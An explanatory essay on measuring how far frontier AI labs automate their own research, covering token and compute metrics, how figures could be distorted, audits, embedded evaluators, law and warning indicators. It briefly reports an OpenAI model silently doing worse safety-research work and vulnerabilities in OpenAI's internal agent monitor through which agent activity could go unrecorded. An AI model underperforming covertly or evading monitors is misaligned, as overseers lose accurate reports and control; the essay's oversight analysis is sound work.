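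A lab's agents can run on another company's chips. Claude was the main coding tool for Meta's engineers in June, so a disclosure that covered only Meta's chips would have missed much of what its agents were doing. Meta now wants staff to use its own coding assistant, MetaCode, instead. As they switch, the agents' share of Meta's compute will rise even if they do the same work. Contractors' use of agents is even harder to count, because a contractor may hand over only the finished code and an invoice.

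The start date of a chart can make growth look dramatic or modest. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, OpenAI's median researcher used $14 worth of tokens a day in late March, so the rise to $600 in mid-August was about 43-fold. Willison read the chart as showing about $150 in June, and from then the rise was only fourfold. The doubling time depends much less on the start date and is roughly a month in both cases, but it can still mislead if a lab starts its chart just before a new model arrives.

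Publishing a median without a total can hide the heaviest use. OpenAI gives the median and the 90th percentile of its researchers' spending but no total. In one week in March, its top user used 210 billion tokens, according to Munis. Even at 50 cents per million tokens, that would be worth $105,000, about 1,500 times what the median researcher used in a working week late that month. By June, the top 1% of users at OpenAI were regularly running agents for more than 60 hours a day. A small team could hand nearly all of its research to agents without changing the median or the 90th percentile. OpenAI's agent-workdays figure would include that team because it is an average over the whole research organisation.

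Different checks would catch each of these, though a determined company could get around most of them:

| Change | Cross-check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing who counts as a researcher | A fixed definition, with headcount published beside each average | Moving people between departments |
| Relabelling internal inference | Comparing coding tools' logs, sorted by user, with the cluster's records, sorted by job | Relabelling both sets of records in the same way |
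| Moving work elsewhere | Counting tokens bought from other labs and used by contractors | Contractors who don't report how they work |
| Choosing a start date | Publishing the whole series | Dropping a measure when it becomes awkward |
| Publishing only a median | Adding the total and the number of users | Padding by a few heavy users, which raises the total |

Distorting several related figures at once is much harder. If the lab that relabelled its internal inference also published tokens per researcher, readers would notice that agents seemed to be processing as many tokens as before on a third of the compute. The lab would then have to claim a sudden threefold gain in efficiency or change the token figures too. That is possible, but it would probably involve more people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

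### When tokens rise and the work doesn't

Honestly reported figures are easy to misread because the number of tokens an agent needs for a task keeps changing. One reason is that agents read the same text many times. A language model normally has no memory of earlier steps beyond the text it is given, so the agent's software resends the instructions, files and results so far at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of text and adds 2,000 at each step, it reads about 3 million tokens in total over 50 steps and about 11 million over 100 steps, which is almost four times as many.

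Newer models may also write out more reasoning before they act. Failed runs and agents stuck in a loop add tokens too. Shopify cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly spikes, and has caught runaway agents this way.

In the following invented example, a research team completes 90 tasks a month before and after it switches to a new model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | 20 | 20 |
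| Tokens read per step | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Tokens written per step | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 900,000 | 1.8 million |
| Attempts | 100 | 150 |
| Completed tasks | 90 | 90 |
| Total tokens | 90 million | 270 million |

The team's token use has tripled, but it has completed no more tasks. Counting only output tokens would not help, because these have also tripled, from 10 million to 30 million. The extra tokens may not be a complete waste, since the results could be better or the tasks harder, but the team would have to look at the results to find out.

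Price changes complicate this further. If the new model costs a third as much per token, the team's spending stays the same while its tokens triple. Prices can also rise. According to 卜, an index of what customers across the market pay per million tokens more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, before falling in June. A lab can remove the effect of such changes by valuing every month's tokens at one fixed set of prices, much as economists adjust for inflation. Even then, the same page may count as more tokens after a switch to a new model, because models don't all divide text into tokens the same way.

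Comparing chip-hours with tokens helps identify repeated reading. Labs can store much of the work a model does when it first reads a text, so reading it again takes far less computing. If tokens triple mainly because agents reread long files, chip-hours should rise by much less, whereas if agents are writing more reasoning, chip-hours should rise more nearly in proportion to tokens. This check can't distinguish useful reasoning from unproductive reasoning, though, and newer chips can process more tokens per hour whatever the agents are doing.

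Tokens per accepted result would reveal the problem in the invented example, where the figure rises from 1 million to 3 million, but the measure is reliable only if someone judges the results well. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Token counts would not reveal this, and a reviewer who accepted such work would make the ratio look better than it should.

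A lab could also give each new model the same set of old tasks and record how many tokens it uses per completed task. If that number triples, the lab can divide its token growth by three. This would only roughly correct for longer reasoning and repeated reading, because researchers also give better models new kinds of work that the old tasks don't represent.

Changes like these are unlikely to explain most of the growth at OpenAI, where the median researcher's output tokens rose 56-fold in seven months. If tokens per task had tripled over that time, the median researcher would still have been giving agents nearly 19 times as much work. Smaller increases in token use are much harder to interpret. If a lab reports that its token use rose by half in a quarter, a new model that generates longer reasoning could account for all of it.

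## Who can check the figures, and must labs report them?

Outsiders can check whether a lab's published figures agree with each other, but a careful lab could make false figures agree. To check the figures properly, someone outside the lab must see the underlying records or have a way to test them. Labs have so far allowed only the easier kinds of checking. No law in California, New York or the European Union requires them to routinely report how many tokens their agents use or how they divide their compute.

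### Publishing the method

A lab should at least explain how it calculated its numbers. OpenAI attached a methods appendix to its September report. The company discloses that it counts support staff as researchers and leaves uncertain outcomes out of its success rates, so readers can allow for both. Publishing definitions also makes it harder for a lab to change them quietly in its next report.

Readers need no special access for this, and any lab could publish its methods right away. But readers can't spot a wrong number, because they don't have the data to recalculate it. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures on code were self-reported and unaudited, and came out days after the company filed to go public. OpenAI's figures are also self-reported.

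Methods also differ between labs. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluation results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Usage data has the same problem because OpenAI measures how long its agents run, while Anthropic grades who led the work. Nobody can tell from these figures which lab has automated more of its research.

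### Reviewing a lab's report

An outside reviewer can test whether a lab's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. The survey had only 16 participants, so one answer could change the result by about six percentage points. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

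METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the report had shown this. It relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Much of Anthropic's evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

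A review like this requires the report and preferably some of the private material behind it. It can catch weak reasoning and some counting errors, but it probably wouldn't catch a lab that relabelled its usage data before writing the report, because the reviewer has to assume the lab is answering in good faith.

### Working inside the company

Evaluators with staff-like access can look for evidence that the lab did not choose to put in a report. METR's work at Anthropic is the best example, and the terms of its access have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes saw only the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms. METR had much wider access for its study of research acceleration, and on 15 October Anthropic announced a further arrangement for six METR employees.

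| | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, published in October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Study of research acceleration, August to October | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report, though Anthropic could decline requests | Redact any non-public information |
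| Arrangement announced on 15 October | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Require redactions in categories set in advance, but not veto findings |

Anthropic made no redactions under the oldest terms, when it had the most control, but removed most of the key evidence from the acceleration study. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more that a company will want to remove, so wider access improves their own judgement more than it improves what the public can check. The newest terms may help by limiting the categories of information that can be redacted, but Anthropic still decides whether a given piece of information falls within them.

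METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on it, which limits the harm from redactions. Without that right, readers might not have known that Anthropic was withholding anything. They might have taken the published evidence for the whole case and thought METR's conclusions poorly supported.

Depending on labs for money or free tokens could also compromise an evaluator. METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from frontier labs' employees, but it does use a significant amount of free tokens from the companies. A lab could withdraw its tokens if it disliked what METR wrote.

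Access to private documents has already revealed information missing from a public version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, so an auditor checking only for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

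Embedded evaluators can still miss whatever the company declines to show them. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for the government and can demand records, while METR has to ask for them. METR can publish its conclusions, though, whereas examiners keep most of their findings confidential. An evaluator that could both demand records and publish its conclusions would be a much stronger check than either.

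### Auditing the compute logs

A financial auditor tests whether a company's records are complete and whether a sample of them matches other evidence. The same approach could work for compute. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, which provide 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If the lab's logs show 15 million chip-hours of work and 0.8 million of repairs and idle time, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other million. That is 6% of the total, but it could be as much as the lab uses for its internal inference.

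The auditor would then pick chip-hours at random and trace each one to a job, the job's purpose, and the person or agent that started it. Picking chip-hours rather than jobs makes large jobs more likely to be checked, which helps because mislabelling a large job could distort the totals a lot. These checks could catch a lab that had relabelled internal inference or left work out of its records.

The auditor would need chip inventories, cloud bills, job logs and staff lists, plus enough of the agents' instructions to tell what the work was for. The auditor would rarely need to see the research results, so a lab might find an audit less threatening than having an evaluator interview its scientists. Sorting the jobs by purpose would still take judgement, for example when an engineer tests an unreleased agent on a real research problem.

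Accountants already check what labs spend on compute, as they did for OpenAI's 2025 accounts, but no frontier lab has published an independent audit of what it used its chips for. The closest plan was a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped it.

Auditors would also have to test whether the logs record everything the agents do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this. The exercise tested security rather than usage figures, but if an agent can get around a monitor, some of the agent's work may be missing from the monitor's records.

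### Proving which computations ran

Technical proof would reduce the need to trust the lab's records. In one approach, the lab makes a digital fingerprint of each job's model, input and output as the job runs, and gives it to a verifier. If the lab later changes a record, the record will no longer match its fingerprint. The verifier then reruns a random sample of jobs on a trusted machine and checks whether the results match the records.

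The verifier doesn't have to rerun many. If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks stays the same whether the lab ran a million jobs or a billion. Long training runs are harder to check, but the lab can save the model at intervals, and the verifier can rerun short stretches between the saved copies.

This method has two practical problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier has to accept near matches without accepting fakes. The trusted machine also needs the model and the prompts, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. The lab could keep the machine on its own premises and let it report only a pass or a fail. Cryptographic proofs could avoid revealing the model, but generating them has so far taken much more computing than the original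 job, which makes them impractical for frontier models.

Researchers have tested parts of this method on smaller models, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have used it to prove how the lab divided its compute. The method can't reveal a job that the lab left off the list, so the verifier would still need to count chips or measure their power use.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a certain model processed certain tokens, not whether the work was useful or whether a person or the agent made the important decisions. Embedded evaluators can better judge both, because they can read transcripts and question researchers. A lab that wanted outsiders to believe both its token count and its account of what the tokens achieved would therefore need both the proof and the evaluators.

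### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main reporting duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

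This is the legal duty closest to the subject, since coding agents are an internal use of frontier models. But the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon or evaded its developer's control. Faster research alone does not count. A lab could hand most of its research to agents, judge a catastrophe unlikely, and send a summary with no usage figures. The public would not see the summary, because the law exempts it from public records requests.

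SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations. A lab might therefore also have no duty to report on its internal use of a model below that threshold, even if the model were doing much of the lab's research.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's law more closely. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not require labs to report token use or how they divide their compute, though the new office might be a sensible place to send those figures.

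The European Union comes closest to requiring compute data. Its general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter must document the total compute used to train each model and give this figure to the EU's AI Office on request. The total doesn't show how much compute went to research agents or to experiments on other models. The code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when assessing risk, but companies are not asked how much of their own research they have automated.

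The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a lab uses only for its own research may fall outside it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can request additional information it needs to check compliance. It could conceivably ask for usage records in a particular case, but labs don't have to report them regularly.

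President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but not how they divided their compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge does not commit a lab to showing auditors its compute logs.

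### Proposals for reporting

Chan and colleagues propose industry-wide totals and confidential reports to governments. They suggest starting both with four of their fourteen metrics: the division of compute, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. The last two would give officials some idea of what the agents were doing with the compute.

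Industry totals protect secrets less well when there are few labs. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three, each learns the combined figure for its two rivals. Averages can also hide the most important change. If three labs give 5%, 5% and 20% of their compute to research agents, the average is 10%. That average would double to 20% if all three labs doubled their shares, but also if the third lab alone went from 20% to 50%. A government could publish the highest figure beside the average, without naming the lab.

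OpenAI has called for requiring companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. It argues that people can't have a meaningful say in AI development if they know about specific risks and incidents but not about how AI is driving research inside the labs. Public reports would let anyone examine the figures, but a legal duty to publish would not make them accurate, so OpenAI's proposal would work much better with an audit.

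Anthropic prefers to give several outside organisations deep access and have them publish their reasoning. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need relevant expertise and should not hold equity in the company. Several evaluators could check one another's work, and Anthropic would find it harder to ignore a criticism that all of them made. Having several would help less if each studied a different subject or if Anthropic redacted the same evidence from all their reports. The company plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

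METR has its own proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or stop AI systems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, makes a related case. It argues that companies' claims about these risks are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. Claims about token use are unusually easy to verify, because a lab can define them precisely and already keeps the records. Claims about how much those tokens speed up research are vaguer.

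### Secrecy and disclosure

Anthropic considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish. It redacted METR's study for a similar reason, that the details could help rivals go faster. This is partly a safety argument, because helping rivals speed up may make AI development more dangerous. It is also convenient for a company that profits from keeping its lead, and outsiders can't test the argument without seeing the information.

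Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents. Publication also lets outside scientists contribute, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, and it lets readers judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Cotra accepts that protecting companies' intellectual property will require some redactions.

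The first of these benefits is hard to separate from the harm that Anthropic fears, since rivals read the same documents. Whether rivals should see a document depends on what they would learn from it. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its agents could help several labs improve their safety, but an account of which training problem its agents had just solved could speed up several labs' research.

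Most usage figures would reveal much less than that. A rival that saw a lab's total token use, capital share and compute for internal inference would learn that agents are worth paying for, but not how to build better ones. OpenAI has already published its researchers' spending and the kinds of work their agents do, and Anthropic has published its automation index. Labs have a much stronger case for withholding estimates of algorithmic progress or details of bottlenecks, which could help a rival decide where to put its researchers. Even Anthropic has argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

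Sensitive details could go to a few people instead. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A government office could adopt similar rules, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Labs could also publish sensitive figures after a delay. A breakdown of agents' work by training stage might be of little use to a rival six months later but still help researchers understand what caused a speedup. Delay works less well for total usage, which has been growing too fast for old figures to be much use.

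## How much warning would these indicators give?

A warning about research automation has to come early enough to act on, and it shouldn't come when nothing has changed. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold meant to give such a warning. The company can see all of its own data, so its experience with the threshold in 2026 is a good guide to how much notice anyone else could hope for.

### Anthropic's threshold

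The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve. Anthropic would reach the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to the threshold.

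The company can also reach the threshold through its overall pace of progress, if three conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at a baseline rate.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- The trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

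Whether the pace of progress counts as doubled depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier wording of the threshold used the rate from 2018 to 2024, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes to the policy. Anthropic now compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions. The recent pace on its internal capability index is about 29 points a year, which is a doubling only if the fastest earlier pace was 14.5 points a year or less. METR's main estimate implies an average of about 15 points a year before October 2025, so the fastest stretch was probably somewhat quicker, and the index alone would fall just short of showing a doubling.

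It is also unclear whether late 2025 belongs in the baseline or in the period being compared with it. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup. If that faster period counts as extended progress without much help from AI, it becomes part of the baseline, and Anthropic would have to speed up much more to reach the threshold.

### From February to November

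METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of later evidence. Part of that evidence was that no one had publicly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field. Waiting for such reports is a poor way to get early warning. METR recommended a larger staff survey with more detailed answers, and asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

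The August report came out on the 14th and covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic had therefore lost its earliest source of warning just as the question became urgent. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's public position that research had not yet doubled in speed.

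METR calculated 1.97 from the private version, and no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish that from, say, 2.03. A threshold at exactly two therefore left Anthropic a lot of room for judgement.

In November, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by October, based on METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled by then.

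Anthropic changed its own position over two weeks, in successive versions of its stock-market prospectus:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that it had failed to identify one in time before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates the passage, in which Anthropic cites internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and says no current model is over the line.
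- **10 November:** It said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The day before the last of these, the safety document for Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change, so someone who followed Anthropic's safety pages but not its financial filings could easily have missed it.

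Nobody knows whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, or when, so we can't tell whether this warning was early or late. If Anthropic crossed it by 15 July, it told the public almost four months afterwards. If the doubling due to AI is still to come, the warning was early. The index began rising faster around October 2025, 13 months before the warning, but that gap doesn't measure how late the warning was, because METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role at first.

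It is sensible to let Anthropic act on expectations, since a company that waits for proof will act too late, but outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen. Redactions prevented METR from describing Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and Zinner points out that the filing omits the models' names, the size of the acceleration and the date. IT之家 notes that sceptics may see such statements in a prospectus as promotion.

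### Does usage rise before progress does?

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for more hours than its people worked for the first time, about eight months after the slope of Anthropic's index changed. This gap doesn't show that usage data arrives too late to be a warning, because the dates come from different companies and mark different kinds of event. Anthropic's date is where a fitted trend bends, while OpenAI's is when the ratio of agent hours to human hours passed one. That threshold has no special significance. If an agent hour is worth a tenth of a human hour, equal hours add only 10% to the lab's labour.

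Comparing dates within one company is safer. At Anthropic, code per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, roughly when the index began rising faster, so agent use and progress rose at about the same time.

By a rough calculation, an alarm based on this code data would have gone off after the earliest plausible crossing but before Anthropic's announcement. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that labour uplift would have to reach about 3.5 for research progress to double. In the simple model where uplift is the square root of the rise in code, that takes about 12 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much in the second quarter. If code kept growing by 38% a quarter, as it did between the first and second quarters, they would have reached 12 times around September.

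OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its only speedup on public scores came in 2024, before its researchers used agents much. Agent use grew enormously in 2026, but no second speedup had appeared by November. The growth in usage may have been a false alarm, or the models that benefited from it may not have been released by then.

Some delay between a rise in usage and a rise in test scores is unavoidable. Agents have to run experiments, the experiments have to yield better methods, and the lab has to train a model with those methods before any score can rise. Usage data can therefore change months before a capability index does.

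A change of trend then takes more time to show in the index. At 29 points a year instead of 15, a lab gains an extra 1.2 points a month. If each model's score could be off by plus or minus three points, the extra progress would take about two and a half months to exceed that error. One high score could still be a one-off jump, so an analyst would want scores from several more models before calling it a trend.

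### How often would token data give a false alarm?

A measure that moves early is of little use if it moves all the time. Imagine 100 labs, of which 20 have research that AI is greatly accelerating. A forecaster looking at one of them at random would start from a probability of 20%. Suppose token use surges at 95% of the accelerating labs, and at 60% of the others, because of new tools, cheaper models or staff who enjoy using agents. Then 19 accelerating labs and 48 others see a surge. If the forecaster's lab is one of these 67, the probability of acceleration is:

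19 / (19 + 48) ≈ 28%

Now suppose the forecaster learns that AI is leading more of a lab's planning. This happens at only 60% of accelerating labs, but at 10% of the others, which makes 12 labs and 8 labs. The probability is then:

12 / (12 + 8) = 60%

The planning measure is the better warning sign, even though it misses eight of the 20 accelerating labs and token use misses only one. A surge in token use is weak evidence of acceleration because it is also common in labs that aren't accelerating. These numbers are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction, since several things besides automation raise token use and few would lead researchers to hand over planning.

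Token data is more useful when it shows no surge. For every accelerating lab with flat token use, there are 32 other labs with flat use, so seeing no surge lowers the probability that a lab is accelerating from 20% to about 3%. Seeing no change in planning lowers it only to 10%. Flat token use at a lab would therefore be quite reassuring, provided the lab wasn't hiding usage elsewhere.

Collecting more usage figures strengthens the case much more if the figures are independent of one another. Five independent measures, each as informative as the token surge, would together raise the probability from 20% to 71%. But spending at API prices, agent-hours, lines of code, internal inference and cloud bills all tend to rise when people use agents more. If all five reflect the same rise in use, the probability stays close to 28%.

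Checking every quarter makes a false alarm more likely. If token use has a 60% chance of surging in any quarter without acceleration, and quarters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without acceleration is 97%. For the planning measure, the chance is 34%. People who hear a false alarm nearly every year will probably stop paying attention.

Whether 28% is high enough to act on depends on the response. A precaution that prevents the harm of ignoring a real acceleration is worth taking at any probability above 20% if that harm is five times as great as the burden of the precaution. A token surge would justify extra monitoring on those terms. If the harm is only twice as great as the burden, the probability must be above 50%, which would require something like the planning evidence.

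### Signs to watch inside companies

Toner and colleagues list seven signs that a company is automating its research. They class all of these as trailing indicators, but some should move earlier than others:

- **How the company divides research spending.** One example is the ratio of compute for experiments that people designed to compute for experiments that AI designed. It would show how far managers trust the agents' research judgement.
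- **Whom it hires and lays off.** A company that replaced junior engineers with research scientists might expect to automate engineering soon. This could be slow to show up, because agents may sideline staff before hiring changes.
- **How large and sophisticated the delegated tasks are.** A company could track how often people review or step in, or for what fraction of improvements AI would deserve first authorship.
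- **What tasks the research involves.** If people keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate, there may continue to be a place for them.
- **How far internal models are ahead of public ones.** A company that relies on AI for its competitive advantage may keep its best model to itself for longer.
- **How quickly training methods improve.** Some companies measure how much less compute they need to reach a fixed training loss, which is a model's error on its training task.
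- **What researchers say.** Their impressions can be wrong, but they know which parts of the work still need a person.

The participants considered delegated tasks, improvements in training methods and researchers' impressions especially valuable. First authorship is a particularly good test because it depends on who made the important contribution, regardless of how many tokens the agent used. Improvements in training methods appear before the next model, so they can reveal faster progress sooner than benchmark scores, but they don't show whether people or agents were responsible.

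Toner and colleagues also arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. Benchmarks could show AI climbing it, and the time it takes to move between the lower rungs might help predict when it will reach the top. But there may be little data on the highest rungs until shortly before full automation, and in January the participants knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. The indicators most likely to distinguish real automation from agents that are merely busy may therefore give the least warning.

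### Ranking the indicators

The table below ranks the main indicators by how useful they would be as warnings. Lead time is the time between a change in the indicator and the appearance of better models, assuming someone can see the change immediately. Nobody has tracked these indicators through enough accelerations to calculate the ratings, so they are judgements.

| Indicator | Lead time | False alarms | Ease of gaming |
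|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in choosing experiments and priorities | Months | Few | Moderate, because someone has to judge who decided |
| Compute for experiments that agents designed | Months | Some | Hard if auditors can see the logs |
| Improvement in training methods | Weeks to months | Few for faster progress, many for AI as the cause | Moderate |
| Share of research that AI leads | Months | Some, from minor extra tasks | Moderate |
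| Tests of research ability | Longest | Many, because a lab may not use the ability | Moderate, because labs can train for the tests |
| Internal inference as a share of compute | Months | Many | Easy to relabel without an audit |
| Tokens and agent-hours | Months | Many | Easy |
| Staff impressions | Weeks to months | Many | Easy |
| Slope of a capability index | None | Few for faster progress, many for AI as the cause | Moderate |
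| Cloud bills and company filings | Usually none after delays | Many | Hard to falsify |

Tests of research ability would rank higher if labs had harder ones. A capability index is a poor source of warning but a good way to confirm a warning from another indicator, and it is the only measure here with a long public data series. Cloud bills rank last, even though they are the hardest to falsify, because even an accurate bill doesn't show what the chips were used for.

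The highest-ranked measures are mostly unavailable outside the labs. Anthropic publishes a figure for the share of work that is AI-led, but it covers far more than planning. No frontier lab regularly publishes how much of its experiment compute goes to experiments that agents designed. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the measures in the lower half of the table.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each has different weaknesses. They would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work. Either change alone might not be alarming, but together they would suggest that a lab was handing control to its agents faster than the quality of their work justified.

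A lab could also use a noisy measure to decide when to look more closely. Tokens are easy to count every day, and a surge could prompt someone to read a sample of agents' logs and check who chose the experiments. This check would rule out many false alarms, but it would also miss some real accelerations, because agents might speed up research greatly while people still did all the planning.

### What a delay costs

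The lead times in the table assume that someone sees the data immediately. Suppose a regulator wants to know when agent use at a lab passes a certain level, and the lab reports quarterly figures six weeks after each quarter ends. If use passes the level just after a quarter begins, the regulator finds out four and a half months later. If use doubles every month, as it recently did at OpenAI, it would by then be about 23 times that level. If the lab instead reported weekly figures a week late, use would be at most 1.4 times the level when the regulator found out.

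The regulator could set the level 23 times lower to compensate, but that would cause more false alarms. In OpenAI's case, an alarm meant for $600 of tokens per median researcher per day would have to go off at about $26. The median passed that amount in spring 2026, when the typical researcher still used agents only lightly.

A delay matters less when we measure it in progress rather than usage, because progress grows much more slowly. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the cutoff date. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points in that time, which would have taken more than seven months at the old pace. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. If so, a 113-day delay would use up more than 30% of the remaining time.

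The amount of warning a lab needs depends on how long its response takes. Anthropic's policy describes "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats from people and models. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are safe. Staff could start recording more activity fairly quickly, but they can't finish a research programme in the few weeks between noticing a surge and training the next model. A lab would need to begin that research well before any of these indicators was conclusive.

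Anthropic's policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. Adopting them would require agreement from rival labs and probably governments, which take longer to act than a single company and currently receive the data later.
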